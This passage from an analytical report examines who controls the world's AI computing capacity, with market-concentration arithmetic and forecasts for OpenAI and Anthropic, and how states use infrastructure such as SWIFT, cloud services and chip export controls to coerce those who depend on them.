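| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union | 28 | 6 (all European companies) |

This count ignores the size of hubs, so the European Union has more of them than the United States despite having less than 5% of the computing power. The count also leaves out machines that companies don't rent to outsiders, such as Meta's.

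American and Chinese companies run 126 of the 132 hubs in the Oxford count, or 95%. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, carefully describes this result as more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. GZERO Media says that American and Chinese technology controls 90% of global computing power, a much broader claim than the Oxford count can support.

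### One number for concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. The index is 100² = 10,000 when one company has the whole market and 100 when a hundred companies have equal shares. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The two largest country shares in 2025, 75% and 15%, contribute 75² + 15² = 5,625 + 225 = 5,850 to the index. The other 10% adds very little if it is spread among many countries, so the index is about 5,900.

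Suppose nine companies hold equal shares totaling 70%. Each has about 7.8%, and the squares of their shares add up to 9 × (70/9)² ≈ 544. This is the lowest possible sum for nine companies that hold 70%, because any inequality among them raises it. If one had 40% and the other eight split 30% equally, the sum would be about 1,700.

The table of owners allows a more realistic calculation for companies. Google adds 625 to the index, Microsoft about 300, Amazon about 156, Meta about 127 and Oracle about 27, for a total of roughly 1,240. If no other owner is larger than Oracle, the remaining 29% adds at most about 150. The index by company is therefore between 1,200 and 1,400, while the newer shares of 72% and 10% give an index by country of about 5,300. Largely the same machines therefore look highly concentrated by country but only moderately concentrated by company.

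The index also depends on which actors are counted together. If the five hyperscalers formed a coalition, their 71% share would contribute 71² = 5,041, nearly as much as the whole index by country. But the index is a poor test of the scenario's premise. Three equal coalitions that together held 90% of the world's AI compute would score only about 2,700, roughly half of today's figure for countries, even though almost everyone else would have lost their machines.

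### Accelerators and everything else

Computing outside AI data centres is much harder to measure. Allianz Trade counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, 45% of the world's, but a bank's small server building and a campus with a million H100s each count as one.

By a rough calculation, the combined computing capacity of the world's smartphones is probably of the same order of magnitude as that of its AI accelerators. Going by the Abilene figures, an H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion operations per second. Apple rated the AI circuitry in its iPhone 15 Pro, released in 2023, at 35 trillion, so by these ratings about 57 of these phones match one H100. It would take a little over a billion of them to match all the AI accelerators in the world at the end of 2025. People own several billion smartphones, although most are slower than the iPhone 15 Pro. PCs, games consoles and company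 servers provide additional capacity.

Nobody could train a large AI model on the world's phones, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly and phones have slow connections and little memory. But a phone or laptop can run a small open-weight model without a data centre.

It is therefore false that a few actors control nearly all the world's computing today. The claim is closest to true for AI accelerators counted by country, since the United States and China together have between 82% and 90% of them. Counted by company, the five largest owners have 71%, which leaves the equivalent of several million H100s to others. ASML and the memory makers do hold nearly all of their own markets, but they sell equipment and parts and don't decide what the finished machines compute.

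Control of ordinary devices is more concentrated than ownership of them. Apple and Google supply the operating systems for nearly all smartphones, and Microsoft does so for most PCs. Updates let these companies change what a device does after someone has bought it, and in most countries Apple also decides which apps people can install on an iPhone. Company servers are more independent, since many run Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy and modify. The small chips embedded in cars, washing machines and factory equipment run software from thousands of different manufacturers, and most of these chips can do little beyond their own task.

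## Is control of computing becoming more concentrated?

Today's shares of AI compute are a poor guide to future ones, because the world's stock grows so fast that most of it is always new. Future shares depend more on who gets the new machines. OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of them, while the split between countries looks fairly steady.

### How fast a share can change

A coalition that starts with less than half of the world's compute and takes half of everything added will approach a 50% share but never pass it. Suppose it starts with 20 of the world's 100 units, and the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, slightly faster than the tripling that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates for 2025. After a year the world has 330 units, and the coalition has its original 20 plus half of the 230 new ones, which makes 135, or 41%. Its share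 rises to 47% after two years and 49% after three.

In general, a coalition's share *s* becomes *a* + (*s* − *a*)/*g* after a year, where *a* is its share of additions and *g* is the growth factor. Each year the gap between *s* and *a* shrinks by a factor of *g*. With *g* at 3.3, initial holdings soon hardly matter. A coalition that started with nothing and took half of all additions would have 45% after two years, almost as much as the one that started with 20%.

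The same arithmetic punishes a leader that stops buying. If the coalition bought nothing in the third year and others took up the supply, its share would drop from 47% to 14%. A lead in compute is therefore something its holder has to keep paying for, at least while growth is fast. When growth is slow, shares move much less in either direction:

| | World stock grows 3.3-fold a year | World stock grows 1.25-fold a year |
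|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| After one year of taking half the additions | 41% | 26% |
| After two years | 47% | 31% |
| After a third year with no purchases | 14% | 25% |

The model ignores chips that wear out, which would speed up both the rise and the fall.

### Why the biggest buyers keep buying more

Developing a leading AI model costs billions of dollars, however many people use it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much, and judges that the spending is not bringing three of them success. Data centres cost even more. IO+'s *How Anthropic and Google plan to challenge NVIDIA's AI dominance* (2026) estimates $30–35 billion per gigawatt of power. The more customers a company has, the lower these fixed costs are per customer.

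AI has large fixed costs, as many industries do, but it also has a shortage of machines, and the company with the best model can earn more from each machine than its competitors can. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that compute typically costs $10–15 million per megawatt a year, while Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Anthropic can spend the difference on training a better model and renting more machines.

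This income doesn't yet cover the whole build-out, so the cycle depends on lenders as well as customers. Patel expects the leading developers to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, when the industry will invest about $2 trillion. His firm projects $11 trillion of investment from 2024 to 2029, of which about $5 trillion would be debt.

Early commitments help too, because suppliers can't expand quickly. ASML's lithography machines need mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, and Patel expects ASML to make roughly 100 machines a year by 2030 if suppliers keep expanding at their current pace. He thinks large payments to every company in the supply chain could raise that figure, but he doubts anyone will make them in the next few years. In an earlier interview with Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that Anthropic had been cautious about reserving compute while OpenAI signed huge deals, and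 that Anthropic then had to turn to lower-quality providers.

Anthropic has since become much less cautious. It has a deal for 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027, with supply running to 2031. According to Epoch AI, investors also lent $34.5 billion for more of Google's chips, drawing over a gigawatt, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion piece, reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company has made $657 billion of infrastructure deals and can't cancel $498 billion of them. A newcomer trying to buy computing capacity in 2027 may find that much of it is already committed.

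Companies are also spreading into each other's businesses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in AI developers that then rent machines from them. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma (2026) cites a US Federal Trade Commission staff report that found such deals bind developers to companies they might otherwise displace and make it harder for new cloud providers to compete. Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026 included $16.8 billion from its stake in Anthropic.

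AI developers are moving towards owning their hardware. OpenAI is designing chips, and Anthropic is buying Google's chips to install with a smaller partner. This could make developers less dependent on cloud companies, but they still rent nearly all their compute.

### Could two companies have most of the compute by 2028?

Patel says that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. If the trend continues, he expects them to control "most of the usable flops in the world" towards the end of 2028. (Flops are calculations per second.)

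This looks difficult on his own figures. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, on top of roughly 30 at the start of 2026. The two companies began 2026 with at most 4. If they take 30% of the 2026 additions and 45% of the 2027 additions, they end 2027 with about 35 of the world's 110 gigawatts, or 32%. To reach half of the total by the end of 2028, they would need 78% of that year's additions.

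Newer chips do more work per watt, which favours whoever has the newest. If each year's chips did 50% more per watt than the previous year's, the two companies would need 61% of the 2028 additions, instead of 78%, to reach half of the world's compute. The required share would stay above 50% however much efficiency improved, because their overall share is an average of their shares of each year's machines, and the earlier shares are all below half. If they took half of the 2028 additions, they would finish with around 40% of the world's compute.

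Patel partly concedes the point. He says it "may be a little difficult" for the two companies to have 100 gigawatts between them by the end of 2028, since they would have to take 70–80% of the capacity added that year. They might need to pay $25–50 million per megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might not want to sell so much. He also thinks regulation, higher interest rates or delays in releasing new models could stop them.

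The companies' known plans are smaller. OpenAI aims for 30 gigawatts by 2030 and expects Anthropic to have 7 or 8 by the end of 2027, according to a 2026 OpenAI memo reported in Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. OpenAI has announced more projects since then, including 8 gigawatts in Ohio. But announced projects may not be built on time, or at all. Tangermann also cites reports that developers have delayed or cancelled about half of the data centres due to open in the United States.

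Epoch AI's calculation gives a similar result, but over a longer period. It estimates that the two companies used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. As the two companies' share nears 100%, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Continuing to quadruple it would then require investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

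The two companies' share will therefore quite likely keep rising, but they would need to increase their purchases sharply to reach a majority by 2028. That would also be a majority of use, which is less than the "control" Patel claims. He counts Amazon's machines as Anthropic's when they run Anthropic's models for Amazon's customers, although Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may be unable to switch such machines to its own research. A landlord that owned its data centres before it had a tenant for them also has a good deal of power. SpaceX, which was in that position, has charged Anthropic and Google $25–40 million per megawatt.

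Patel has commercial interests in this subject. His company sells analysis, consulting and data, as he explains in an interview transcribed by Versolexis, and demand for these presumably grows with excitement about compute. It is also a heavy customer of Anthropic. 鉅亨網's *SemiAnalysis創辦人揭AI產業真相！*, an article from a Taiwanese financial news site, puts its AI spending at about $11 million a year for 90 staff, who mainly use Anthropic's coding tool. The same article reports lower forecasts from him for new data centres: 20, 30 and 50 gigawatts over the same three years. He may have been counting something slightly different, but the gap suggests that these numbers are rough. OpenAI's memo is also obviously slanted, since it compares the company favourably with Anthropic.

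### Regional shares to 2031

The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031 projects much less change between regions. Measured in gigawatts, it puts the United States at a little under 70% of the world's AI compute in 2031, China at 15%, Europe at just over 5% and everyone else at about 11%. The American and Chinese shares would contribute about 5,100 to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, slightly less than they do now. Measuring in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing capacity because its chips do less work per watt. The forecast puts China's current share at about 11% by power but 5% by computing capacity.

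These shares rest on several assumptions:

- European companies and governments complete most of the data centres they have announced, and European policy stays about as ambitious as it is now.
- China's share rises in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project.
- Large projects in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil go ahead, although the forecasters admit that some may fail.
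- The United States gets whatever is left, so an error in any other region's estimate changes the American share.

The forecasters also favour a much larger European build-out. In their scenario's hopeful epilogue, Europe's share reaches 15%, with most of the gain coming from America's share. Forecasting a 5% share for Europe by default makes their case more urgent. But their method probably doesn't exaggerate Europe's weakness, because they count announced projects that may never be built.

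The growth rate may be the most important part of the forecast. The forecasters expect shortages, mainly of lithography machines, to slow the growth of AI compute from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. At 1.25-fold, a coalition's share of all compute takes about three years to move halfway towards its share of newly added compute, compared with about seven months at 3.3-fold. Whoever leads when growth slows could therefore keep the lead for years without buying very much.

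China could change this. Patel thinks it might add 50 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2029, but mostly with weaker chips, so this would be equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American capacity.

### What would a crash do?

All this assumes that investment continues. Patel estimates that $1 trillion of investment needs about $250 billion of revenue a year for six years to pay off, according to 聯合新聞網's *美明年AI支出將達GDP的5% SemiAnalysis預測金額逼近2兆美元* (2026). At that ratio, the $11 trillion his firm projects would need about $2.75 trillion a year. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $600–700 billion in combined revenue by December 2027, which would be extraordinary but still far short of that amount.

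By late November 2026, investors were nervous. Fat Tail Daily's *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that chip shares had fallen roughly 40% from their June peak and that Anthropic's shares had dropped below their initial offering price. Fat Tail Daily sells investment advice, but Krugman's *After the Bubble Bursts* also reports a 27% fall in hyperscalers' shares and a steep rise in the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds.

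Many commentators compare the boom in AI data centres with America's railway boom. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* says that the United States spent 2.24% of GDP a year on the transcontinental network between 1870 and 1890, and cites an estimate of 3.63% a year for AI data centres from 2025 to 2032. The historian Richard White told the journalist Derek Thompson that most busts of the railway era, including those of 1873 and the 1890s, began with a railway depression. After the crash of 1893, bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised many bankrupt lines into a few large systems.

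Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that an AI bust could let the dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Companies that borrowed to buy machines would be the most likely to sell. CoreWeave already pays 16% interest on its long-term debt, according to Common Dreams. Consultants quoted in Fierce Network's *Frenzied investment in AI is headed toward mass consolidation* expect start-ups to merge or sell first, then smaller AI cloud companies, and the largest platforms only after several years. Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* imagines slower growth forcing even Anthropic, a leading AI company, to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple because of its compute commitments.

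A crash would also make computing cheaper, which could help people who can't afford it now. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that this may not spread the benefits as widely as past busts did. Earlier infrastructure builders often couldn't collect enough revenue to justify their investment, whereas today's cloud companies are well placed to extract revenue from everyone who builds on their machines. The article does suggest that a crash could leave behind useful open-weight models.

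The railway comparison is weakest on durability. Track lasts for decades, while a bankrupt company's chips lose most of their importance within a few years if the world's stock keeps growing quickly. But a crash would probably slow that growth, so the purchased share would last longer. Buyers would also get buildings and grid connections, which last much longer than chips. It is less clear whether the giants would have cash to spare, since Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during one recent quarter.

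### What could spread computing out?

The compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, estimates that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a task that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Dylan Patel says the cost of routine tasks with a fixed standard of quality, such as checking documents, falls about 60-fold a year. Costs may fall faster than compute needs partly because chips improve and suppliers compete.

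Open-weight models let outsiders benefit from this without training anything. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Patel says that Anthropic will have more than 5,000 megawatts by the end of 2026, while leading Chinese developers other than ByteDance have only 100–200 each, yet don't seem far behind to the public. He also says that almost anyone can rent machines, download a Chinese model and sell access to it at a profit. This gives small cloud companies a reason to bid for compute, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to pay more for it.

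But open-weight models depend on somebody continuing to publish them. A three-month lag might also matter a lot in a race where AI speeds up AI research, though it makes little difference to a hospital that wants help with its paperwork.

Training a model across distant sites would let many owners pool their machines. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that it trained on computers contributed from around the world. But Prime Intellect started from a model that Alibaba had trained, so a large company had already done the most expensive part of the work. Patel says that training across several sites remains hard even for the leading companies, and that Anthropic's initial training of its Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months.

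Running models is much easier to spread across sites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that both companies are looking for existing sites of 20–30 megawatts in Europe and the United States. This would spread out the machines but not control of them, since the same two companies would be using them.

Rival chips also have a limited effect on concentration. Google's chips weaken Nvidia's position, but Anthropic is one of their largest buyers, and TSMC makes both Google's chips and Nvidia's. Nvidia has a commercial reason to want many customers. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, Patel argues that Nvidia's chief executive is funding smaller cloud companies to create a "multipolar world". The independence of these companies is doubtful, though. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of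 big technology companies, noted in 2025 that CoreWeave, which Nvidia had backed, depended almost entirely on large customers such as Microsoft.

Running AI on personal devices spreads control the most, because users don't have to rent computing from anyone. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single high-end gaming chip could run open-weight models about as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. But most people don't own such a chip, and data centres compete with phones and laptops for memory. Patel expects the memory shortage to add hundreds of dollars to the price of iPhones and MacBooks in 2027.

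Efficiency may also help the largest owners. If a new method makes every chip three times as productive, an owner of a million chips still has a hundred times the computing power of an owner of ten thousand. The smaller owner can now do things it couldn't do before, which helps if the aim is to keep essential services running. But in a contest, the larger owner can still run a hundred times as many copies or attempt something harder.

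Demand can also grow faster than efficiency. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day, but Amazon's and Meta's rose. The AI Now Institute argues that cheaper AI will lead people to use so much more of it that cloud companies will profit anyway, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox. Prices so far support this. By April 2026 the cost of renting Nvidia's chips had risen about 48% in a few months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026), even though models were becoming more efficient.

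Customers may not choose the cheap models anyway. Patel says the newest and most expensive model often costs less overall for open-ended work, because it needs fewer attempts and produces less text along the way.

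## How can those who control computing infrastructure coerce those who depend on it?

Whoever runs a piece of infrastructure can cut people off from it or watch what they do with it. Both practices are much older than AI. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on international communications and made extensive plans to use it against its enemies' economies. This example comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), an influential account of how states use shared networks as weapons.

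### Why networks grow hubs

Farrell and Newman, who are political scientists, describe much of the world economy as networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties between them. A node with far more ties than the others is a hub. Hubs can form without anyone planning them, for several reasons:

- Newcomers are slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many connections.
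- Many services become more useful as more people use them.
- Central nodes learn more than others, so others connect to them to share in what they learn.
- Large suppliers often have lower costs.

Once a hub exists, leaving it is hard because even a better alternative may be of little use to one customer until many others move there too.

The article's main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a single New York bank was developing. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT, and the banks had come to depend on it instead.

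Farrell and Newman argue that these networks tend to become more unequal and that most hubs are in rich countries, especially the United States. Earlier scholars, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, had expected imbalances in the networks to shrink as more connections formed.

### Cutting off and watching

The chokepoint effect is a state's ability to shut others out of a hub or penalise them for using it. The panopticon effect is a state's ability to collect information from whatever passes through the hub. The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate.

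Governments have used SWIFT both to monitor payments and to cut off banks. In 1992 SWIFT refused to give its records to an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena, and SWIFT found this hard to resist because it kept a copy of them in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used them to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, banned SWIFT from serving Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list. Getting the ban lifted became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 deal provided for this.

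To do either of these things, a state needs legal authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator obey. Farrell and Newman think the United States would have struggled to expel Iran from SWIFT in 2012 if Europe had firmly opposed it, because SWIFT is based in Belgium. But when the United States threatened sanctions again in 2018, SWIFT removed important Iranian institutions even though the EU objected. A company that does business in America may obey the American government even if its headquarters are elsewhere.

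The article says the United States spied on the internet for years but largely avoided using it to cut others off. American officials believed an open internet served their country's interests, and they had few legal tools to make technology companies exclude anyone. That restraint has since weakened, at least for chips and cloud services.

### Chips, cloud services and AI models

A supplier's power over its customers varies with what it supplies:

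| | What a cut-off stops | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | New machines and spare parts; chips already delivered keep working | Who bought how many |
| Cloud services | Everything the customer runs there, often within minutes | How much computing the customer uses and when, and its data unless encryption hides them |
| Closed AI models | Every application that relies on the model | Questions and answers, though contracts may limit what the supplier keeps |
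| Open-weight models on the user's own machines | Future versions only | Nothing |

The chip industry has hubs mainly because of scale and experience, which help explain why so few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia also benefits from its programming software, CUDA, which developers use partly because so many others do. The American government can block sales of chips made in Taiwan because its "foreign direct product rule" covers many goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

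Cloud services give their providers more immediate power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. All three are American, so a European customer that switches between them remains under US authority.

Closed AI models can be easier to replace if competitors offer similar ones. In 2024 OpenAI told developers in China, where it had never officially offered its service, that it would block their access to its models. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered to help them switch.

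### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company had stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked whether an American email provider had to comply with such a warrant even if it had decided to store the emails abroad.

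Congress settled the question in 2018, before the court could rule, by passing the CLOUD Act. The provision, as published by GovInfo, requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Moving data to a European data centre therefore doesn't protect it from disclosure if an American company still controls it.

Under the Act, officials still need the appropriate legal order, which for the contents of messages is usually a warrant. In some cases, a provider can object that obeying would break another country's law. A provider doesn't have to decrypt data it can't read, so customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys. AI is harder to protect this way because computers normally have to decrypt data before working on it, though some newer chips can hide the data from the machine's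 owner while processing it.

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he couldn't. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* also reports Microsoft's reply that no European company had been affected in recent years. Even if such demands are rare, customers can't rule them out.

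Customers who worry about this can't easily leave. A French Senate report on a bill to protect data in the cloud describes foreign providers as a risk to sovereignty. But the committee narrowed the bill, partly because it might cause financial and technical difficulties for some local authorities.

The CLOUD Act gives the American government access to evidence but doesn't authorise it to cut off anyone's computing services. Information still makes threats more effective, because a government that knows what backups a target has can judge how long the target would hold out.

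### When does a threat work?

A threat to cut someone off can work if holding out would cost the target more than giving in:

*monthly loss × months until the target has a substitute > cost of complying*

The supplier must also be able to bear its own loss, or the target has little reason to believe the threat.

Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $10 million a month, and the country would need 12 months to find a substitute. Holding out would cost $120 million. If complying costs $50 million, the country should comply. If it had a backup it could get running in 3 months, holding out would cost only $30 million, and it should refuse. The two costs are equal if replacing the service takes 5 months.

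Suppose also that the supplier would lose 4 a month in sales. A 12-month cut-off would cost it 48, which it might accept for a concession worth 60. If the country's allies retaliated and doubled the supplier's loss to 8 a month, the same cut-off would cost 96, more than the concession is worth.

Losses are rarely the same every month. A hospital that loses its patient records might lose 60 in the first month and 5 in each later month, once its staff have adapted. If its backup takes 3 months to start working, it would still lose 70, more than the 50 it would lose by complying, so it needs a backup that works almost at once.

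Giving in can also invite further demands. If the country's backup cost 60 to build, it wouldn't be worth building to avoid a single demand of 50, but it would be worth building to avoid two, which would cost 100. This would be true even if the supplier carried out one cut-off before giving up, because the backup and the cut-off would together cost 60 + 30 = 90. Each threat therefore gives the target more reason to prepare for the next one.

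### What outages reveal about dependence

Accidental failures give a rough idea of the first part of the loss. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. Farrell and Newman cite this as evidence of how much depends on the roughly 300 cables that carry 97% of internet traffic between continents.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. They were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at about $500 million. Other large American airlines also used CrowdStrike but recovered sooner, so the damage depended partly on each customer's own systems.

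A fault at Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours on 20 October 2025. Snapchat and several British banks were among those affected. Many of the people affected had no contract with Amazon but used companies that did. A government that listed only its own contracts with a cloud provider could therefore badly underestimate how much its country depends on that provider.

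Outages are weak evidence of how long replacement would take. People expect the service to return, so few switch, and the supplier is doing all it can to help. A deliberate cut-off could last much longer, but it might come with a warning that gives the target time to prepare.

### What happened after real cut-offs

In the five cases below, the time that the target needed to find a substitute ranged from days to years.

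In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refining company in which Russia's Rosneft has a 49% stake. A few days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other office services. Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required this, moved its email to an Indian provider and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services after about a week. The refinery also cut its output that summer, but mainly because the sanctions made it harder to ship and sell fuel.

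On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Israel's military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft (2025) said its terms of service prohibit such use and hired a law firm to investigate. In September Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for the unit responsible, Unit 8200. It continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

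The unit had apparently moved the recordings before Microsoft cut off its access. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces The Guardian's account, which says they left a Dutch data centre within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the military commented. Microsoft ended its own involvement, but there is no sign that this ended the surveillance. The panopticon effect was also weaker than one might expect, since Microsoft began investigating only after journalists reported what its customer was doing.

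**Starlink in Ukraine.** Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to communicate and to fly drones. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022. Its sources said that troops lost contact with each other and that an attempt to encircle Russian forces stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

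Reuters also reported in early 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off from Starlink while pressing it for a minerals deal. Musk denied this. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement that April, but it also depended on American weapons and intelligence, so the agreement doesn't show that a threat over Starlink worked. European governments looked at Eutelsat's OneWeb as a substitute, but it had about a tenth as many satellites as Starlink, leaving Ukraine dependent on Starlink.

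The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had switched to a Swiss provider (Quell 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Microsoft's president replied that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court (heise online, *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Microsoft accepts that Khan lost access to his account. It maintains that the court decided who could use its accounts (Briefly, *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*).

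The International Criminal Court turned to openDesk, a German alternative to Microsoft's office software. To prepare for further US sanctions, it had stopped using Microsoft's software by September 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). A defence lawyer at the court said instead that Microsoft ended the relationship, according to Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC*, which repeats his claim from the Russian state news agency TASS.

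Buying from European suppliers didn't fully protect the court either. The Russian technology site CNews reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, had also dropped the court as a customer for fear of American sanctions. A substitute supplier helps in such a case only if its owner is willing to risk sanctions.

On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the whole International Criminal Court (ICC). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," according to The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026). The court rejected the sanctions, and eight countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, issued a statement supporting the court.

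The sanctions forbid Americans to supply the court with goods or services without a licence, but the US Treasury issued four licences on the same day. The broadest covers the court's ordinary operations and expires on 7 April 2027, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. According to Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), the State Department says that this gives the court's member countries time to address American concerns, and that it may adjust the licence depending on their progress.

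A separate licence covers "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software" (Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026). Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, told Cybernews that he sees it as an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for digital independence. The United States exempted services that the court had already begun to replace. The US threat now rests more on banking and other everyday services, where the court may have fewer alternatives. Two judges already under sanctions have said they lost the use of their bank cards.

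**Chip controls on China.** In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its stated aim was to slow China's military development, so the controls mostly just denied China technology, and there was no concession China could make to end them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and the department tightened the limits a year later. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented machines abroad, bought from smugglers and invested in Huawei's alternatives. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, so the restrictions have held China back for years. Even so, Chinese developers have produced good models with the chips they have.

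The United States had more trouble coercing China, which could retaliate. In April 2025, during a trade war, Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and Beijing limited exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need. In July, Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over magnets. Chinese officials then discouraged their companies from buying the chip, saying it might have security flaws, which Nvidia denied. They probably also wanted to protect Huawei's sales and avoid depending again on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

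### When leverage lasts

Coercion succeeded most clearly when the target had no quick substitute and could end the cut-off by meeting specific demands. Iran's banks had no real alternative to SWIFT, and the Iranian government accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for their reconnection and relief from many other sanctions. In April 2018 the United States barred American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese manufacturer of telecommunications equipment. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. In June it agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and replace its board, and the United States lifted the ban in July.

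But Farrell and Newman point out that the ZTE ban also seems to have made the Chinese government reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. ZTE, which had only weeks to find a substitute, gave in. The Chinese government had years and started building one. A government that coerces a foreign company can therefore lose leverage over that company's country.

It is unclear whether the later controls on AI chips were worth that loss. If AI becomes much more powerful before China can make enough good chips, a delay of several years might be worth more to the United States than any concession it could have won. If China catches up first, the United States will have used up one of its strongest forms of leverage.

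Allies could do more damage to American leverage than adversaries could. Farrell and Newman argue that America's allies in Western Europe are the most likely to control important hubs or be able to build alternatives. These allies generally tolerate American power over the networks because they gain more from it than they lose, but that could change if the United States used it against their interests. In Anderson's *US sanctions* (2026), the scholar Benjamin Thorne suggests that Washington may see the International Criminal Court as an "institutional pilot", or trial run. If other institutions believe this, they have a reason to leave American suppliers before anyone threatens them.

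Surveillance can last longer than a cutoff of service because the people being watched may not know about it. The US Treasury used SWIFT's records for almost five years before newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. European governments still let it continue because they received some of the intelligence.

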